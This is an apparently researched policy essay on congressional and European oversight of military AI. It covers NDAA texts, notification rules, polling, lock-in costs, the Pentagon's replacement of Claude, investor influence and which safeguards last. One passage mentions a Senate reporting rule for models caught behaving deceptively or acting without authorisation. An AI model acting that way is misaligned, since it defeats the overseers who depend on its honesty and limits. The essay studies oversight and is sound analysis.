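Basumallik and colleagues note that the Senate text doesn't mention the deputy defence secretary's power to waive the senior review, so it is unclear whether that power would survive. They suggest that Congress might keep some power to waive and let the rules expire after a year or two, so that it has to reconsider them. An expiry date would address Senator Rounds's worry that AI policy goes out of date within months, but the statute would lose much of the permanence that makes it worth having.

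Other senators wanted to go further. The *HALO Act* (2026), a bill from Adam Schiff, would require accountable individuals for each system it covers, including semi-autonomous weapons that use AI to "generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". This comes closer to covering the officer's program than the directive does, although lawyers could still argue that software in a command post isn't a weapon system. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill would have banned AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee left that ban out.

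### The House text and the final bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved a less demanding version in early June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The Pentagon would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, and the new policy would have to "preserve existing human command responsibility for the use of force". It would also need procedures for identifying who authorises, supervises and ends an attack. Those procedures might help in a case like Tan's drone swarm, but the Pentagon would write them itself.

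*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) describes a year of public disagreements between Congress and the Pentagon, which helps explain why Republicans accepted a Democratic text. The committee sent its bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it despite his own amendment, because of its cost and because Trump had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. His second reason points to a limit on everything in the bill, since a president who ignores Congress about starting a war may not follow its rules on software closely.

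Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, but the Senate's had not moved beyond committee. On 22 October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress to include strong limits, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*. The next text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Carter (2026) reports in *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* that it gives Trump the defence budget he asked for, apart from a further $350 billion in mandatory spending. The Senate committee's rules will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the version that both houses pass and the president signs.

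A rule on AI has a good chance of becoming law if it is part of the annual act, because Congress nearly always passes the act. The December text also contains a forestry act and a water projects act, so a member who disliked the rule would have to vote against much else to stop it. The bill's size also makes a rule easy to lose, since negotiators can drop a paragraph without any member having to vote against it.

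### Europe leaves it to national governments

The European Union's AI Act is the most extensive law on AI in any democracy, but it doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The EU's treaties leave national security to its member states. Constantin (2026), in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*, notes that in a dispute like Anthropic's, a European developer that refused a military use would have only its contract to rely on, and no AI regulator could step in. Because the exemption covers only systems used exclusively for these purposes, a company that sells the same model to hospitals and to an army still has to follow the Act for the hospitals.

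The EU has set one binding limit on military AI through its funding rules. The 2021 regulation that created the European Defence Fund, worth nearly €8 billion over seven years, forbids grants for lethal autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control over strikes on people, with an exception for early warning and defensive countermeasures. Governments can still pay for the prohibited weapons from their own budgets.

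Britain's defence ministry has gone further than most national authorities. In November 2024 it issued Joint Service Publication 936, which its staff must follow when they develop or use AI. The publication requires staff to assess ethical risks and name people responsible for managing them. But its rules mostly set out a process rather than forbid particular weapons, and ministers can change them without a vote in Parliament.

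A parliament can ban a weapon before an international treaty does. Belgium banned antipersonnel mines by law in 1995 and cluster munitions in 2006, each two years before the corresponding treaty. In 2018 its parliament also called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons and asked that Belgian forces not use them, but it did so in a resolution, which a government can ignore.

### Telling the legislature within 72 hours

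A legislature can't enforce a limit on a system it doesn't know about. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026) write in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* that no legislature has ever reviewed the authorisation of an autonomous cyber weapon before the weapon acted. They propose requiring governments to notify a legislative committee within 72 hours of authorising one. The requirement would cover offensive systems that can start a cyber operation without a person approving it at the time and that might affect civilian infrastructure. Purely defensive tools would be exempt.

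The government would confirm that it had established who deployed and who commanded the system, and that it had weighed the likely civilian harm against the military gain. It would also describe the targets and the foreseeable side effects. The committee would not see the secret evidence behind these statements, but it could question the technical staff in private and publish a redacted summary. It is much harder for several people to keep a false story consistent under repeated questioning than for someone to write a false summary. Malik and colleagues admit that nobody has tested this idea on committees that handle secrets.

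They then looked at six oversight bodies, in Australia, Britain, France, Germany, India and the United States, and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice today. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often also keep particular operations from them. So almost every country would have to change its law first, including those with the strongest committees.

American law already requires the military to notify the congressional committees that oversee the Pentagon within 48 hours of certain sensitive cyber operations and some lethal operations outside major war zones. The requirement depends on where the operation happens and how sensitive it is, so a strike in a declared war may never be reported, even if software proposed the target.

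The proposal covers only cyber operations, but it would suit other military AI quite well. American forces struck too many targets in Iran for a committee to read a notice about each one, but it could read a single notice that Central Command was about to use Maven to propose targets, and then ask how old the target files were.

Companies are another possible source of information. The U.S. Senate bill would require large AI contractors to tell the Pentagon within 72 hours of learning about an acute national security risk, such as a model being stolen, behaving deceptively or acting without authorisation. The defence secretary would then have seven days to tell the armed services committees. This would be a real gain for Congress, but it would get the information through the Pentagon. The rule is also about faults in the model, so a developer that saw officers approving targets in three seconds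 each would not clearly have to report it.

### What surveys find

Most people say they oppose autonomous weapons. In 2013 the political scientist Charli Carpenter had the polling company YouGov ask 1,000 Americans about completely autonomous weapons in war, and 55% were opposed and 26% in favour. In late 2020 Ipsos put a similar question to nearly 19,000 people in 28 countries for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. The question described weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, unlike drones operated by people. Of those asked, 62% were opposed, 21% were in favour and the rest were unsure.

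The campaign wanted that answer, though the wording is fairly neutral. A bigger problem is that the question didn't mention an enemy. In *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016), Michael Horowitz tested how mentioning one affects Americans' answers, using two survey experiments that randomly assigned people to different versions. Those who read that other countries or armed groups were developing autonomous weapons were significantly more willing to have the United States develop them too. People were also much more willing to use the weapons if doing so would protect American troops.

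These are the two arguments a government is most likely to make before and during a war. Citizens seem to respond to a rival's weapons much as governments do in the security dilemma, so peacetime polls probably overstate how much opposition would remain once fighting started.

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (2024), by Ondřej Rosendorf, Michal Smetana and Marek Vranka, reports that Americans' attitudes to autonomous weapons also depended significantly on whether they believed these weapons made more errors than weapons under human control. The experiment, which used a large sample, found only limited evidence that concern for human dignity drove opposition. Yet in the Ipsos survey about two-thirds of opponents chose the reason that machines should not be allowed to kill. People may sincerely hold that principle and still give it less weight when they judge a particular weapon. If so, public support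 for limits will weaken as the software improves, just as an army's own reasons for caution do.

These surveys covered weapons that act without a person. They show little about what people think of a program that proposes targets for an officer to approve, which is how American forces mostly used AI in Iran.

The rush to download Claude after Anthropic's break with the Pentagon is weak evidence of what voters think, because downloading an app takes a minute and the people who did it were not a random sample of voters.

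### When voters can't see and don't rank the issue

Public opinion affects a government only if enough people will act on it. Suppose 60% of voters oppose autonomous weapons, but only one in fifty of them would change their vote because of it. Those voters, 1.2% of the electorate, could decide a close race, but only if the candidates disagreed about the weapons. Most voters care more about prices, jobs or immigration. A local drone factory gives a representative a much more concrete reason to vote for the weapons.

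Organised groups can partly make up for this. In June Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged both armed services committees to keep final decisions about lethal autonomous weapons with service members. Senators introduced several bills that month, a few months after the Anthropic dispute and the strike on the school. Zaza Tsotniashvili, a professor in Georgia, told O'Shaughnessy and Oyer that Congress was responding to public and allied concern. The timing fits his explanation, but it fits equally well if senators were reacting to the dispute, the strike and a presidential memorandum, and would have introduced the bills without any polling on the issue.

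Secrecy is the harder obstacle. Political scientists distinguish "police patrols", in which legislators look for violations themselves, from "fire alarms", in which they wait for outsiders to complain. Legislators tend to prefer fire alarms because patrols take more work. With military AI, there is often nobody to raise the alarm. The family of a person killed in a strike can't tell whether software proposed the target, the officer who knows is bound by secrecy, and the supplier may not see how its software is used. Journalists revealed Claude's part in the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.

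Briefing a committee in secret doesn't solve this, because its members can't tell voters what they have learned. Senators Ron Wyden and Mark Udall sat on the intelligence committee and knew about the secret interpretation of the Patriot Act that officials used to justify the phone-records programme. In 2011 they warned on the Senate floor that people would be angry when they found out about it, but they weren't allowed to explain why. Congress renewed the powers that week, and ended the bulk collection only after Snowden's disclosures.

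## How investment and early purchases make an approach hard to reverse

Lock-in occurs when an earlier choice persists because reversing it has become costly. Congress did not end the bulk collection of Americans' phone records until 2015, more than a decade after the National Security Agency began it. Armies can come to depend on a new system in much less time, and a legislature that wants to change the system then needs both the votes and the money to replace it.

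### Why armies keep what they have

Suppose the officer's command post has used the same targeting program for five years. The supplier stores the target files in its own format, so moving them to another program takes months and may lose the dates when analysts last checked each building. Hundreds of officers have learned to use the program, and instructors have written courses on it. Army lawyers have already approved it, so they tend to judge later programs against it, much as Bode expects operators to treat familiar equipment as normal.

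Organised interests also make an approach hard to reverse. The supplier has employees in several congressional districts and lobbyists whose job is to keep the contract, while the civilians who would be protected by a more careful program live abroad and don't know about it. The US Air Force spent most of a decade trying to retire the A-10 attack aircraft, but Congress kept blocking it, led partly by members with A-10 bases in their states. Those members also had a military argument, because soldiers on the ground valued the aircraft. An army may keep a system simply because it is good, so keeping it doesn't prove lock-in.

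A bad system can survive even when everyone agrees that it is bad. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a change to the program would cost $150 million and bring benefits worth $20 million a year. At a discount factor of 0.9, the benefits over an unlimited period add up to 20 / (1 − 0.9), or $200 million, so the change is worth making. But an official who expects to leave in three years counts only 20 + 18 + 16.2, or about $54 million, and leaves the system as it is. The official would have to look 14 years ahead before the benefits covered the cost.

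| Cost of the change | Who would make it |
|---|---|
| Below $54 million | Even an official with three years left |
| $54 million to $200 million | Only someone who looks further ahead, up to the distant future as the cost nears $200 million |
| Above $200 million | Nobody, on these figures |

The cost usually rises as the program spreads. Requiring the screen to show the evidence for each target might cost $5 million before the army buys the program, $40 million once a few headquarters use it, and $150 million once all of them do. Even at that last stage, Congress could help by paying $100 million, which would leave the official with a cost of $50 million, just under the $54 million benefit.

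A longer time horizon doesn't help if the benefits go to other people. If three-quarters of the $20 million annual benefit comes from avoiding harm to foreign civilians, and the army ignores that part, it counts only $5 million a year. Even over an unlimited period, that is worth $50 million, so the army would still refuse to spend $150 million.

### How the Pentagon removed Claude

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic gives outsiders a rare measure of how long such a change takes. When Hegseth announced the ban on 27 February, he said Anthropic would keep serving the military for "no more than six months", according to Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026). On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, set a 180-day deadline. CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*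 reports that her order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare, as well as contractors' work for the Pentagon. Only Davies could grant an exemption, and only for critical work with no viable alternative.

Davies then issued an almost identical memo on 2 April, which restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline from 2 September to 29 September, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026). The new memo no longer called Anthropic an unacceptable supply-chain risk. Judge Lin had blocked the government's first measures a week earlier, which may explain both the second memo and the omission. The Air Force didn't issue its own order until 21 May, although the order was less than a page long.

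In mid-March the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving off the Anthropic products in use in the Iran war, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026). TechRepublic's *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* gave an early estimate that finding and installing a replacement would take three months or longer, partly because staff had built their planning routines around the model.

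On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models. Vincent reports that the work on Maven had moved "months ago" and that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. In early October, BBC News Mundo's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had stopped using the company's tools. The removal took about seven months, one more than Hegseth had allowed, and part of it happened during a war.

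### How replaceable a leading model is

In early February, Claude was the only model of its kind on the military's classified systems. The Pentagon could remove it by October, which suggests that even a leading model is fairly easy to replace. Several competitors had models of similar quality, and all these models take in text or images and return text. Engineers can therefore put a new one behind the same interface, though they have to test it and rewrite many of the instructions.

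It is much less certain that the replacements work as well. Michael said that people using Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found Grok much faster than either. But he was defending his own decision, and users' preferences don't measure how many targets a model gets wrong. Nobody has published error rates from before and after the change. One official told Vincent that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems. The official blamed the limits of the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform, where users can't build agents, so this comparison is also weak evidence about the models.

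Michael's 90% is also hard to interpret, because he didn't say whether he was counting users, programs or computing time. The figure leaves out much of the industry that supplies the Pentagon. Software companies build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it bought sends requests to Claude. The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) cites a warning that contractors might struggle even to confirm that their software contains no open-source code from Anthropic. It also cites a prediction of "a flurry of waiver requests".

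Anthropic's most capable models may have been harder to give up. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* that parts of the National Security Agency lost access to Mythos 5 only in June.

The Pentagon also had a public order from the president to make the change, so an official with three years left had a strong personal reason to carry it out, whatever the long-term benefits. An ordinary request for a better screen or a longer review would not have that kind of support.

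The Pentagon's switch away from Claude also became hard to reverse once it was finished. The switch was nearly complete by the time the appeals court in Washington upheld the designation of Anthropic on 25 September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). If the judges had ruled for Anthropic, the Pentagon could have brought Claude back but would have had little reason to pay for a second move.

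Michael said that relying on one model was a mistake, whoever made it, because the leading company can change from month to month. The Pentagon now uses several models, so a refusal by any one developer has less effect. Having several would help just as much if an official wanted to drop a model because it had failed a safety test.

### What stayed when the model changed

The Pentagon replaced Anthropic's model, Claude, inside Maven, but officers kept using the platform to find targets. Claude was the easiest part of the system to replace, and replacing it also removed Anthropic's two prohibitions. The any-lawful-use clause stayed in the Pentagon's contracting policy.

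Maven is becoming more permanent. In March 2026 the deputy defence secretary, Steve Feinberg, reportedly ordered that it become a programme of record, which gives a system its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. In August 2025 the US Army had already combined 75 contracts with Maven's maker, Palantir, into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. The Army doesn't have to spend that much, but each office that wants data software now has an approved supplier and less reason to look for another.

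A doctrine, an army's settled ideas about how to fight, is harder to replace than software. Suppose a headquarters is organised to strike 500 targets a day and has let most of its analysts go because software does their work. If a new commander wants people to examine each target for ten minutes, the reviews alone would take about 83 hours of work a day, more than ten full-time shifts. The headquarters would have to hire analysts and train them in checks it no longer teaches. It would also have to rewrite war plans based on 500 strikes a day and agreements with allies who expect that pace.

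A command is even harder to undo because it employs people who will defend it. If Hegseth's Autonomous Warfare Command opens as planned, a senior officer will argue for its budget every year, officers will build careers in it, and towns near its bases will want it to stay. The Pentagon does sometimes close commands, however. It closed Space Command in 2002, though Trump set it up again in 2019. Defence Secretary Robert Gates closed Joint Forces Command in 2011 despite strong opposition from politicians in Virginia, where it was based, but the Pentagon moved many of its functions elsewhere.

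### Money for military technology

Investors have become one of the organised interests in military AI. The data company PitchBook counted about $49 billion in venture capital deals for defence technology in 2025, up from about $27 billion in 2024. Its category includes companies that also sell to civilians, so much of this money didn't go into weapons or AI. But the broad category alone can't explain such large growth.

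High valuations give investors a reason to oppose, early on, any rule that would make autonomous weapons harder to sell. In June 2025 Anduril, an American company that makes drones and the software that controls them, raised $2.5 billion at a valuation of $30.5 billion, about 30 times its 2024 revenue of roughly $1 billion. In early 2026 it was reportedly negotiating another round at roughly double that valuation. Investors who pay such prices expect governments to buy far more from the company later, so the rule would hurt them even if the company hadn't yet built the weapons.

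The dispute with Anthropic may have strengthened this interest. Chiacu and Sanders's *Anthropic Remains Lone Holdout As Pentagon Signs Up Seven AI Firms* presents the break as a reason for the military to use more suppliers, which gives small defence start-ups an opening. Those start-ups now have some stake in keeping the Pentagon's terms as they are, because a large competitor that refuses those terms leaves more business for everyone else.

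Expected defence revenue matters much less to a general AI company than to a start-up that sells only to armed forces, which would give up its whole business by refusing their terms. The Pentagon contract was worth about 1% of Anthropic's annual revenue, so the company could refuse the terms without losing much of the income its investors expected.

### European funds and their exclusion lists

For years, many European funds pushed in the opposite direction by keeping exclusion lists of companies whose shares they would not buy, often including arms makers. Exclusion rarely stops a large company from raising money, because other investors buy the shares, but it can matter a good deal to a start-up with few possible backers.

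Since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, funds and public lenders have loosened many of these rules. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, used to finance a project with both military and civilian uses only if more than half of its expected revenue came from civilian uses. It dropped that test in 2024 and agreed to finance some purely military projects in 2025, though it still excludes weapons and ammunition. In March 2025 the Swiss bank UBS lifted a ban on its sustainable funds investing in companies that earn more than 10% of their revenue from conventional weapons. Allianz Global Investors, a large German fund manager, relaxed its exclusions that month.

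Norway's sovereign wealth fund, one of the largest investors in the world, shows how exclusion rules can conflict with investment in the AI industry. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament paused the fund's ethical exclusions while a commission reviewed them. Ministers had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the biggest American technology companies because of their work for Israel. Excluding a maker of cluster bombs had cost the fund little, but these companies were among its biggest holdings and made up a large share of the world's stock market, so giving them up would have been expensive.

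Treaties still influence what these lists contain. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed that certain EU rules for sustainable investment should exclude only makers of "prohibited" weapons, meaning landmines, cluster munitions, and biological and chemical weapons. Autonomous weapons are missing because no treaty bans them. If most EU members joined a treaty banning them, even one without the United States and Russia, campaigners could ask the Commission to add autonomous weapons to the list. Programs that propose targets would be harder to add, because a company may sell the same software to hospitals.

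### Anthropic's investors

The clearest case of an investor leaving Anthropic had little effect. In early 2026, 1789 Capital, a venture firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner, reportedly abandoned an investment worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The firm describes its mission as "patriotic capitalism", and BNN Bloomberg (2025) reported that its assets had grown from $150 million to more than $1 billion within about a year. Some accounts attribute the withdrawal to the dispute with the Pentagon, but the firm could have had other objections, since Anthropic had also hired officials from the Biden administration and opposed parts of Trump's AI policy.

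Even $500 million would have been less than 2% of the $30 billion that Anthropic raised from others early that year. An investor can influence a company by withholding money only if the company can't readily get it elsewhere.

The investors who stayed disagreed with one another. Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, spoke to six of them in March. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected the company's position but thought it had to be realistic, because America's adversaries were pursuing the same capabilities "with far fewer constraints". He was describing the security dilemma. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to benefit the company and said Amodei would have been right even if it didn't. Six people are a small sample of more than 270 investors, and the largest shareholders matter most.

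Those shareholders worked mainly in private. Lightspeed and Iconiq, two of the bigger ones, contacted other investors to look for a solution. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, met both Hegseth and Amodei but reportedly declined to take Anthropic's side when he and Hegseth discussed the subject. Amazon had competing interests because it owned part of Anthropic and also sold cloud services to the Pentagon. Within two months it had signed its own agreement for the military's classified networks. Anthropic kept its two prohibitions, so any pressure from its investors was not enough to change its position.

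Some of the largest investors may have had little reason to press harder, because an investor with stakes in both Anthropic and OpenAI loses little when a contract passes from one to the other. *Norms fading, investors make bets on AI rivalry* (Torrence and Mascarenhas, 2026) describes how the two companies increasingly draw on the same investors, and reports that Sequoia and Altimeter were both expected to join Anthropic's financing in February.

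### Did the designation hurt the company?

Anthropic lost some customers because of the designation, including some that the law didn't require to leave. Capital Brief quotes an investor, Harstrick, whose start-ups were replacing Claude because they were "very strict in their interpretation of the requirements". Companies with large defence contracts have good reason to be that careful. Lockheed Martin was also expected to remove Anthropic's technology from its supply chain.

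But the company gained customers elsewhere. By its own count, reported in Fortune (2026), more than a million people a day signed up for Claude in the week after Hegseth's announcement. Its annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in one quarter, according to The Next Web. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Anthropic Raises $13B Series F at $183B Post-money Valuation* (2025) records a valuation of $183 billion in September 2025. Investors valued the company at $380 billion shortly before the designation and at $965 billion in its next big funding round afterwards, when it raised $65 billion.

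So the designation did no visible damage to the company's revenue or valuation. It might still have reduced both, because nobody knows how fast Anthropic would have grown without it. A loss of $1 billion, within the range Anthropic warned the court about, would be only about 3% of the new annualised revenue, and demand for its models was rising so fast that it could hide such a loss.

This is only limited reassurance for other developers. Anthropic had some of the best models in the world and customers waiting to buy them. A company with flat sales and one large defence customer would not have that growth to cover its losses, and its investors would probably urge it to sign.

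### Who controls the votes

Most companies that sell shares to the public give the buyers votes, and with enough votes shareholders can replace the board, which can then replace the chief executive. Anthropic has made this almost impossible. Its October 2026 filing to go public describes two layers of protection, which Fortune explained that month in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...*

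The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the company's board, and its trustees may not directly own the company's stock. On almost everything else, one special share carries 50.1% of the vote, and the seven co-founders hold it through a separate company they own. If every other shareholder voted to accept the Pentagon's terms, they would have 49.9% of the vote and could not elect a majority of the directors.

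The founders' control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days, so five of the seven would have to leave. The trust's power has no end date, but the trust can be amended, so how well it protects the company depends on the people who have to approve amendments. Shareholders can also still sell their shares. A falling share price would make it more expensive to raise the next $65 billion and would hurt employees whose pay includes shares, so the founders might compromise without any vote.

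The structure also protects the founders' decisions, whatever they are. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold just over half of the votes in its parent company, Alphabet, but Google still dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. Shareholders who wanted to restore the pledge could not outvote them. If Anthropic's founders come to think that models are reliable enough for autonomous weapons, as Amodei's own argument allows, the votes that now protect the prohibition would also protect a decision to drop it.

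### Making oversight hard to remove

Lock-in can also keep oversight in place. Suppose dropping an approval step would save an army $20 million a year in staff time, but the step is built into the program's software, records and every training course, so removing it would cost $150 million. An official with three years left will keep the step, for the same reason the official in the earlier example kept a bad program.

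Many safeguards take little work to remove. A commander can cut the time for each review from two minutes to 20 seconds by sending more targets, without changing the software or removing the approval button from the screen. Safeguards are most likely to last if they would take work to remove or if somebody powerful wants to keep them.

| Safeguard | How long it has lasted | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
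| Coded locks on American nuclear weapons | Since the 1960s | Leaders want them, because they prevent unauthorised use |
| The Pentagon's legal review of new weapons | Since 1974 | It need not cover programs that propose targets |
| An independent office for testing weapons, required by Congress | Since 1983 | The latest budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds |
| Senior review of autonomous weapons | Since 2012 | No weapon had gone through it by 2019 |
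| Google's pledge on weapons | 2018 to 2025 | The company could drop it alone |
| Anthropic's two prohibitions in Pentagon use | 2024 to 2026 | The Pentagon changed supplier |

These few cases suggest that approval steps and tests last longest when engineers build them into equipment or Congress requires them. Private companies' promises have the shortest record. The senior review is an intermediate case, since any defence secretary could have abolished it but none has so far. Horowitz, who helped write the current version of the rule, told Breaking Defense that Trump's June memorandum contained "a lot more continuity" than change. The review might have met more opposition if it had blocked many weapons.

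A safeguard can also remain in law after the staff who operate it have been cut. In 2022 the Pentagon began a programme to reduce civilian harm, and Congress wrote its research centre into law. The Trump administration reportedly cut most of the programme's staff in 2025, before the war with Iran. To keep the safeguard working, Congress would have had to protect the jobs and the budget as well as the centre's existence.

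Audit logs have lasted in civil aviation, where American regulators have required flight recorders on airliners since the late 1950s. Investigators, manufacturers and airlines use the recordings, so a proposal to abolish them would meet wide resistance. Military targeting has no comparable shared record. Armies keep their logs to themselves, so few outsiders would notice if an army stopped keeping them.

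The removal of Claude suggests that a targeting log should be built into Maven rather than into the model. Claude Gov gave prompts a risk score, and that record presumably ended when the Pentagon removed the model. A log in Maven would have continued under the next supplier, and each new model would have had to provide the information the log required. Companies that had already paid to meet the requirement would then have a reason to defend it, because dropping it would help competitors that hadn't.

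Shared contract terms could work similarly, but they are too new to have a track record. Contracting offices tend to copy standard language for years, which should help the any-lawful-use clause last. They could as easily copy a paragraph requiring a log of each recommendation and a new test after each model change. The Pentagon could put such a paragraph into the first contracts for Autonomous Warfare Command, before any supplier has built a product without those features.
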